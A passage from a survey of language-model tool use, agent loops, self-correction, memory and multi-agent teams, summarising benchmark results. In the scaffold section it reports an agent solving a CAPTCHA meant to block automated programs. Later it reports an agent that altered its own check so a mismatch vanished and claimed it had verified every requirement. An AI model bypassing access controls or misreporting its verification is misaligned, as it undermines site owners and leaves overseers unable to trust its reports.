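| Dateset (dates) | Calendar | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| WebQuestions | Wikipedia search | 18.9% | 26.3% | 29.0% |
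| TriviaQA | Wikipedia search | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

Switching off the tool calls is a better control than using the original GPT-J, which scored only 7.5% on ASDiv, because some of the improvement on that benchmark came from the fine-tuning itself. Search helped less than the other tools, probably because the search engine was crude and the model could not rephrase a failed query. The model could make only one call per question, so it could not look up today's date and then use it in a search.

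### One word problem in text and in code

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had the model write its whole solution as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. In their opening illustration, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. The chain of thought adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. A program for the same problem could be:

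```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

Python returns 74, which is correct. The chain of thought did its sums correctly but subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, and a program that did the same would also produce 62. An interpreter does remove arithmetic errors, which is more useful with larger numbers. If the bakery had baked 6,482,915 loaves, only the first line of the program would change.

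To test this, Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard (the GSM8K-Hard of Sprague and colleagues' tests) by replacing one number in each GSM8K problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Their model was Codex (code-davinci-002):

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program and interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

When the problems use large numbers instead of small ones, the interpreter's advantage over chain of thought grows from 6 points to 38. The researchers checked 25 problems by hand and found that in 16 the chain of thought was nearly the same with either size of number, so the failures were usually in the arithmetic. Writing code was not enough by itself, since Codex scored only 23.2% on GSM8K when it had to work out the result of its own program without the interpreter.

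Two other results suggest that the interpreter is less essential on easy arithmetic. When the answer was chosen by a vote among 40 samples, chain of thought scored 78.0% on GSM8K and programs scored 80.4%, which narrowed the gap from 6 points to 2. Better models also make fewer mistakes. GPT-4o, using chain of thought alone, later did about as well on GSM-Hard as Codex had with an interpreter.

### Retrieval and WebGPT

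Retrieval gives a model text from an outside collection. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage z into a list of numbers d(z), and another turned the question x into a list q(x). The system picked the passages with the largest products d(z)·q(x), usually five or ten of them, and gave each a probability p(z | x) proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)). A language model then read the question together with each passage. The probability of an answer y was

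p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved passages.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this system got 44.5% right with a 400-million-parameter language model, while an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval got 34.5%. Lewis and colleagues also asked who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With Wikipedia from 2016, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, but only 4% of the 2018 ones. Switching to the 2018 Wikipedia raised its accuracy on the 2018 leaders to 68%, with no further training.

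That system searches once per question. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) let the model conduct the search. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase and quote a passage. At each step, the model received the question, the current part of the page and a short summary of its progress. It could take up to 100 actions before writing an answer from the passages it had quoted.

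GPT-3 could not use these commands, so Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a reward model. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

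Neither figure measures the value of browsing alone. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, so selection accounted for much of the quality. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. The system did better than GPT-3 without a browser, though GPT-3 also lacked the extra training and selection.

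### Whether tools extend what a model can solve

A transformer can in theory solve any polynomial-time problem if it writes enough tokens, so a code interpreter mainly reduces the number of tokens it needs. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, point out that a Python loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, whereas checking each number in text takes at least ten million. For any fixed token budget, there are some problems that a model can solve by writing a program but not by working through them in text.

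They also prove that tools let a model produce some outputs that would be practically impossible without them. The proof uses a black box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input. A model that can query the box gets the string at once, while a model that cannot has a 2⁻ᵐ chance of guessing it. The result is plainly correct, but it concerns missing information rather than reasoning.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to use Python and compared it with the ordinary model on 512 hard competition problems:

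| Attempts per problem (k) | Text only, pass@k | With Python, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 16 | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts, the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems that the text-only model did not, measured as a share of all problems, and missed 1.8% that the text-only model solved. It was about 9 points ahead even on the problems least suited to computation. Some models used code to test a conjecture on a few cases before proving it, which may explain part of that lead. But only the Python model had received the extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. Training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because earlier research had found that such training on text alone often lowers pass@k at large k. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also found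 that the benefit varies by subject and is very small in geometry.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, whereas a model of fixed size can look up any number of facts in a database. In small models trained from scratch, the size needed to recall 95% of the facts from memory grew in proportion to the number of facts, but with a database it stopped growing (Odonnat, 2026). The models with a database memorised answers at first, and learned a general way to query the database only once there were enough facts. Related facts took fewer parameters to memorise, so the limit is looser for real knowledge than for the random biographies in these tests.

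Calling a tool repeatedly can also matter. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, which are an alternative to transformers and have a fixed amount of memory. A fixed memory has finitely many states, so it cannot produce the growing range of answers that longer problems require. Neither a chain of thought nor a single tool call removes this limit, but repeated calls to an outside memory do. With repeated calls, a model trained on sums of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers. Ordinary transformers don't have this limit because their memory grows with the text.

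### Tools that models ignore or misuse

In Toolformer's tests, models below about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most tools. Among models that can use tools, larger ones may gain less. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) gave models tools for exploring a codebase's structure in addition to plain text search. The average gain in finding the right functions was 6.3 percentage points larger for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters than for the 32-billion-parameter version. A 4-billion-parameter model with the tools still did not match the largest one without them. Gemma 4 12B gained nothing because it failed to submit an answer in 55% of its runs, whichever tools it had.

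Large models sometimes ignore useful tools. *Lomekwi* (2026) offered models several tools, one of which could solve the problem outright. Qwen3.5 27B averaged 0.2 tool calls per problem and scored 0.02 for recognising the useful tool. It was the best of the tested models at solving the problems by hand, so it had less need for the tools. When the prompt added that one of the tools could solve the problem, without naming it, the model averaged 5.6 calls and scored 0.60. An evaluator who saw only the result without the hint would have badly underestimated what the model could do with tools.

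A tool can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates gains from losses for models that can crop and zoom into images. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the tool. When the tool is available, the model fixes 12 wrong answers by calling it and 3 more without calling it, since the changed prompt alone can alter an answer. It also loses 5 correct answers after calling the tool and 4 without calling it. The score rises to 66, a net gain of 6 points from 24 changed answers.

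Search is particularly risky when the model should say that a question has no answer. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) finds that extra retrieval can lower scores on SQuAD v2, which includes such questions. According to *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, code can also mislead a model if it runs but contains a logical error, while a crash may help by making the model revise its solution.

### When search finds the answer itself

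A search tool can inflate a score if the benchmark's answers are online. Suppose 10% of the questions have published answers and the model would otherwise get 30% of those right. If search finds every published answer, the score rises by 7 points with no improvement in reasoning. The leak affects only the run with tools, so all 7 points look like a gain from the tool.

Schick and colleagues guarded against this by turning off Wikipedia search on T-REx and related tests, whose statements came directly from Wikipedia. On WebQuestions and TriviaQA, they turned off the question-answering tool, which had been trained on Natural Questions, another of their test sets. Live web search is harder to control because pages published after the benchmark can reveal its answers. Evaluators can instead use a fixed collection of pages, as Lewis and colleagues did, and remove any that contain the benchmark.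 This makes the test less like ordinary web use, but any gain from search then has to come from finding and using evidence.

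## Agent loops that act, read the result and correct errors

In an agent loop, the model reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so it can correct mistakes before it finishes the task. Models fix many of the mistakes that a failed test or an error message exposes, but they are much less reliable at finding their own mistakes without new information.

### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop its best-known form. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". With the limits and error handling that scaffolds commonly add today, it looks like this:

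```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
while steps and money remain:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish(answer):
        return answer
    if action is badly formed:
        result = error message
    else:
        result = run(action, time limit)
    context = context + thought + action + result
return "no answer"
```

A thought is a short chain of thought, and it changes nothing outside the context.

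Yao and colleagues used the largest version of PaLM and put a few hand-written example runs in the prompt. For questions to be answered using Wikipedia, the model had three actions. `search` returns the first five sentences of a page, or similar titles if the page doesn't exist. `lookup` finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and `finish` submits the answer. One example run answers a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The answer is the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

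| Thought (shortened) | Action | Result (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area, then its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in Colorado |
| This doesn't mention the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two regions |
| I need the one in the United States | search[High Plains (United States)] | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
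| That is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The third action fails, but the result shows why, and the model corrects the error in its next action. A system that searched only once, using the original question, would not have looked up the High Plains.

The scores were less impressive than the example. FEVER, the second benchmark here, asks whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.

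| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | HotPotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Vote among 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, then a vote if it finds no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, then ReAct if no answer wins half the votes | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotPotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting without access to Wikipedia. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. Because the two methods failed in different ways, combining them worked best.

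The loop did better on tasks that require exploration. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent carries out household chores, such as finding a mug and examining it under a lamp, in rooms it has not seen. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for a version that acted without writing out thoughts and 37% for an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of chore. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

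It is less clear that thinking between actions caused these gains. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, rewrote the ALFWorld examples so that all the thoughts came at the start. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 46.6%, although Claude Opus's dropped from 56.6% to 50%. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task also raised GPT-4's score, to 36.6%. Performance fell sharply without examples of the same type of chore. These results are evidence against the value of interleaving thoughts with actions, and against the idea that the models were planning in any general way. The experiment didn't test the value of feedback, because the models could still read the result of each action in every variant.

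### Starting, stopping and handling errors

ReAct was originally limited to seven steps on HotPotQA and five on FEVER. Longer runs did not help, and under 1.5% of the runs that ended in a correct answer used every step allowed. Agents now work for hours. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allowed up to eight hours per task on Terminal-Bench 4, a later version of the command-line benchmark. They ran five models in several scaffolds and compared runs of the same task, which lets readers see what the scaffold contributed.

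In one task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move some text in an image. Under two different scaffolds, it started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit, so the program waited for input indefinitely. The scaffold openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing instruction, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. The scaffold PI has no default time limit for commands, so Kimi received no further text and the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. Under PI, 34 runs failed because commands never returned. GPT-6 Astra has this problem less often because it sets its own time limit on most commands.

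Stopping rules involve a similar trade-off. The scaffold OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats an identical failing action, which saves money if the model is stuck. The rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text it was supposed to insert. Kimi avoided this mistake under openJiuwen, which has separate commands for writing and editing files, so a better command would have helped more than a better stopping rule. Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a model reaches the limit on how much it can write in one turn. PI ends the run, whereas openJiuwen has the model continue from its partial reasoning. Of the 100 runs openJiuwen resumed this way, 48 scored above zero.

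Telling a model to continue isn't always right. GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. Two scaffolds ended the run at that point, and the task failed. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, sent its standard message to continue working. The model then installed a speech recogniser, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task. The benchmark counts this run as a success, but many users would prefer the runs that stopped.

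### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of success is (1 − e)ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. If the loop catches and repairs a share r of the errors, the chance becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
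|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |

Repairing half of an agent's errors has the same effect as halving its error rate. It doubles the length of task that the agent completes in 50% of attempts, so a modest improvement in recovery can matter a lot on long tasks.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in several ways. Tasks differ in difficulty. If the model is 99.9% reliable per step on half the tasks and 98.1% on the rest, the average is still 99%, but the success rate over 100 steps is 53% instead of 37%. Errors also cluster within a run, because a wrong conclusion stays in the context and affects later steps. ReAct's repeated actions are an extreme case. In Li and colleagues' comparison of Terminal-Bench runs, agents responded to a failure with repetition 11% of the time in runs that failed and 1% of the time in runs that passed. Many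 errors also don't make the run fail, as with the failed search for the High Plains.

The repair rate r also depends on whether the error is visible. Li and colleagues examined 192 occasions on which something visibly went wrong, such as a failed command. The most common response was to diagnose or patch the problem, which worked in 116 of 133 cases (87%). An error with no visible sign is much harder to repair, because the model that made it also has to notice it.

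### Retrying with written notes

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a second loop around the first. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note about what went wrong. The scaffold then resets the task and adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping at most the last three notes. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp was, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded.

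An agent that wrote notes between attempts completed 130 of 134 games within 12 attempts per game, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without notes. The scaffold prompted a note when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions, so it could detect many failures without access to the solution. On HotPotQA, however, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one to decide whether to retry. The rise from 39% to 51% for GPT-4 with ReAct therefore depends on information that a real user would not have.

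For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own. This raised GPT-4's HumanEval score by about 11 points, but its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The results differed because the model's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. These false positives, which also limit repeated sampling, made the loop stop too soon.

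Shinn and colleagues also separated the tests from the notes, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| | No written note | Written note |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Model-written tests | 60% | 68% |

Notes improved results when they explained a failed test. They made results worse when the model had to assess its programs without test results, because it edited programs that were already correct. Each 8-point difference amounts to only four problems, so this is weak evidence by itself, but later work found the same pattern.

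Notes, which can include only what the model has understood about a failure, also failed to help on WebShop. The researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't useful.

### Feedback from the model itself

*Self-Refine* removes outside feedback altogether. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. The prompt keeps all the earlier versions and criticisms, and the loop can end when the criticism says that nothing needs changing. The results with GPT-4 vary greatly by task:

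| Task | One attempt | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Readable code | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| A sentence that uses up to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Faster code | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The percentages for conversation are the shares of comparisons in which judges preferred each version, so equal quality would give 50% for both and the 49-point gap isn't a rise in accuracy. The contrast with GSM8K is still clear. A wrong step in a calculation often looks fine and is harder to spot than a concept missing from a finished sentence. ChatGPT's feedback on its own GSM8K solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The gain on mathematics rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers for the models.

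Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the reported success at self-correction came from unfair comparisons. They asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether the first answer was right:

| | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two reviews | CommonsenseQA, first answer | CommonsenseQA, after two reviews |
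|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every score fell. Most of the tests used only 200 questions, so some of the drops could be due to chance, but others are very large. Asking a model to look for problems seems to push it towards a different answer whether or not there is a problem.

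Earlier studies had found gains because their scaffold checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. With this help, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Each question has only five options, so after a wrong answer, trying up to two of the other four at random under the same stopping rule would fix half of the errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%. Nearly all of the gain could therefore come from the stopping rule.

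Huang and colleagues also found that some first attempts were poor because the initial prompt left out detailed requirements. They reran *Self-Refine* with its original prompts on a task that involves using a list of concepts in a sentence, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they moved the requirements from the feedback prompt into the first instruction, a single attempt scored 81.8%, using one call instead of seven. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

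### When a second look helps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and largely agreed with Huang and colleagues. They found no convincing case of models correcting themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or after large-scale fine-tuning for the purpose. It also worked on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those with answers the model can check part by part. They identified producing feedback as the bottleneck, since models can often use good feedback when given it.

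More recent results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on GSM8K, reading comprehension and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

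change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

Revision raises accuracy only if A, the share of first answers that are right, is below R / (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers the model fixes and H is the share of right answers it spoils. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. It gained 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. On the reading task, Llama 3.1 70B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled just 5.4% of its right ones, but it lost 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right, which is above its threshold of 87%.

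The smaller model's gain is probably weak evidence of self-correction. Its first answers scored about as low as its direct answers in Sprague and colleagues' tests, and its 43.0% after revision was only about half of what it scored there with an ordinary chain of thought. It may have improved simply because the second attempt gave it room to reason.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the errors stronger models still make are deeper. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that, beyond some length, longer attempts at self-correction are associated with lower accuracy in small models.

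Huang and colleagues' objection still applies to current agents, even though they can run tests and inspect files. Li and colleagues read 45 failed Terminal-Bench runs by Kimi under openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model ended with a report, and each time it said it had verified all the requirements. One task was to design a games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. The model fixed most of the faults, then eliminated the remaining mismatch in its own check by comparing different frames of the two videos. When the scaffold sent its standard request to check everything again, the model spent seven more turns using the same faulty comparison. The hidden test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. Outside feedback has to come from a source that the model's own misunderstanding cannot affect, and a test that the model designed may not meet that condition.

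### SWE-agent's commands and displays

If recovery depends on what the model gets to see, then better displays should raise scores even when the model stays the same. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with first demonstrating this by experiment. Its developers removed or changed one feature at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
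| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |

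The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use terse command-line editing tools, which made mistakes likely and hard to see. The syntax check added 3 points by rejecting broken edits before later steps could build on them. Showing the model only 30 lines of a file or the whole file lowered the score, presumably because 30 lines leave out necessary context and a whole file makes the relevant part hard to find.

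An interface that suits people may not suit a model. A model that stepped through search matches one by one, as a person does in a text editor, did worse than one with no special search tool. It tended to look at every match, which used up its budget. SWE-agent instead lists the matches briefly and, if there are too many, prompts the model to narrow the query.

A difference of 3 points is only nine tasks, so the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain. The features also suit 2024 models, and the same group's later mini-SWE-agent works with little more than a command line.

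### Agentless: a fixed sequence without a loop

SWE-agent's results show that a well-designed loop beats a badly designed one. They don't show that fixing bugs requires a loop in which the model chooses every step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, replaced it with a fixed sequence:

1. The model reads the bug report and a list of the repository's files, and picks the suspicious ones. It then narrows these down to particular classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit.
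2. It writes several candidate patches for those places.
3. The scaffold runs existing tests, along with a model-written test that reproduces the bug. It uses the results to filter the patches and picks the most common one that remains.

For the username bug, the model would probably find the validation rules file from the file names, and an outline of that file would show both classes with the faulty pattern. The model would never need to choose between searching, reading and editing.

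With GPT-4o, this sequence solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite at about $0.70 per task. SWE-agent scored 18% with the older GPT-4 Turbo, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of removing the loop. But the result shows that a free-running loop wasn't necessary for a competitive score at the time. Li and colleagues still cite it as the example of competitive software repair without such a loop.

Agentless may have worked because its fixed sequence has few decisions, which the error calculation suggests gives errors less chance to compound. The model also cannot get stuck repeating an action, and having several candidate patches and a set of tests offers some protection against a bad edit. Like SWE-agent, Agentless also benefits from showing the model small, relevant pieces of code and using software to check what the model writes.

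The weakness of a fixed sequence of steps is that the developers have to know the steps in advance. If the model picks the wrong file at the start, no later step sends it back to look again. That risk is acceptable for bug reports, which mostly call for the same routine of finding, editing and testing. A fixed sequence would fail in ALFWorld, where the agent can't know which drawer to open next until it has looked in the last one.

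## Memory, context management and teams of agents

An agent can build on its earlier work only if it can still read a record of it. On a long task, that record outgrows the context window, so the scaffold has to shorten it, store parts of it elsewhere or divide the work among several copies of the model. These teams can do much better than a single agent on work that splits into independent parts. On other tasks, much of their reported advantage comes from using more computation.

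### Why long runs get harder

If each step of an agent loop adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a 200,000-token context window is full after 200 steps. By then the model has read about 20 million tokens in total, because it rereads the history at every step.

Accuracy can fall well before the context window is full. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, list several reasons from earlier research. Long text spreads a model's attention more thinly, irrelevant passages can mislead it, and models often overlook information in the middle of the text. Du and colleagues, whom they cite, found that length lowers performance even when the model retrieves the relevant facts perfectly.

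An agent's history is especially hard to work from because it contains failed commands, old versions of edited files and ideas the model has dropped. SWE-agent, for example, solved slightly more tasks when the scaffold shortened older results.

### Summaries, notes and stored records

SWE-agent shortens old results by a fixed rule. Another method, compaction, has the model summarise the history once it reaches a set length, and the scaffold then replaces the old text with the summary. If the scaffold in the example above replaced the history with a 10,000-token summary every time the history reached 50,000 tokens, the model would read about 6 million tokens over the 200 steps instead of 20 million, and the window would never fill up.

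The summary may leave out something the model needs later. If an agent corrects the username pattern in one class and the summary says "fixed the username pattern", the agent may never go back to the second class. The survey of agent efficiency by Yang and colleagues describes several ways to manage this risk. MemAgent keeps a memory of fixed size and overwrites it as the task goes on, which limits computation but means that lost information can't be recovered. ReadAgent keeps the gist of a text and looks up the original when the model needs it. HiAgent divides the history by subgoal and can retrieve the full record of any subgoal.

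An agent can also write notes to a file outside the context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research agent that saves its plan before it starts searching. The scaffold cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens, so the agent could otherwise lose the plan during a long run.

Other systems store facts or records of past runs and search them when a new task begins. MemGPT moves text between the context window and a larger store, an idea taken from the way operating systems move data between memory and disk. Mem0 extracts facts worth keeping, then adds, updates or deletes entries as new information arrives. These methods require extra model calls, so they save computation only if the stored records prevent enough repeated work.

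### Skill files

A skill is a stored procedure that an agent can reuse. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines one as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure (instructions, code or both), T determines when it is finished, and R is the name and inputs the agent uses to call it. A skill for problems like the username bug might apply whenever a program accepts invalid input. Its procedure could be to search the whole repository for the faulty pattern, fix every copy and test each one. Scaffolds can keep only a short description of each skill in the prompt and load the rest when needed, so a large library takes up little of the context window.

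Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, built its own library of programs. According to Jiang and colleagues, the scaffold proposed increasingly complex tasks, and when the agent succeeded at a new one, the program it had used became a candidate for the library.

More recent results suggest that the source of skills matters a great deal. Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark from February 2026, curated skills raised the share of tasks that agents passed by 16.2 percentage points on average, whereas skills the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. The self-written skills contained mistakes or advice that was too specific. A smaller model with curated skills could also outperform a larger one without them.

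This fits the evidence on self-correction, where extra text helped mainly when it gave the model new information. Voyager's programs had at least worked once in the game. The gain from curated skills must also depend on how closely they match the benchmark's tasks, so users with less suitable skills should expect a smaller gain.

### Dividing work among agents

An agent can also save space in its context window by handing a subtask to a subagent, a fresh copy of the model. The subagent starts with only its instructions, works in its own window and returns a short result. If it reads 100,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token result, the main agent's history grows by only 1,000 tokens.

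Teams of agents commonly take one of three forms. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The scaffold then takes a vote or has a model choose the final answer. In a lead-and-worker system, one agent divides the task among the others and combines their results. In a pipeline, agents with different roles work in stages. ChatDev, for example, gives agents job titles such as chief executive and has them write software together.

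Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that plans the research, starts three to five subagents in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to search further. Anthropic asked both this system and a single agent to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the list among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

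On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 40% to 76%, for example, would be a gain of about 90%. Anthropic does not report either system's score or how many tokens each used on the test. In ordinary use, its agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

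Anthropic says that teams of agents work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The 90.2% gain came from a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of that gain came from tokens. Both BrowseComp figures are also correlations, and a run may use more tokens because it is making progress.

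Still, a team can use more tokens than a single agent can, because each subagent has its own context window. But upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Delegation also caused problems. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave the vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic also considers most coding less suited to teams than research, because fewer parts of a coding task can be done in parallel.

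### Which tasks benefit from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team designs:

- Independent workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them or taking a vote.
- A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns the work and checks the results.
- Members of a decentralised team discuss the task with each other until they agree.
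- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets workers communicate directly.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of the models on two more, which makes 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Prompts and tools stayed the same. The limit on total steps was also equal, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than a single agent. These are the average success rates for most of the designs on five of the benchmarks:

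| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

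Relative to a single agent, the centralised team scored 80.8% higher on Finance Agent, and independent workers scored 70% lower on PlanCraft. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, independent workers did about as well as one agent (35.0% and 34.4%), and the centralised team did worse (27.8%). Averaged over all team designs and benchmarks, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%. The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

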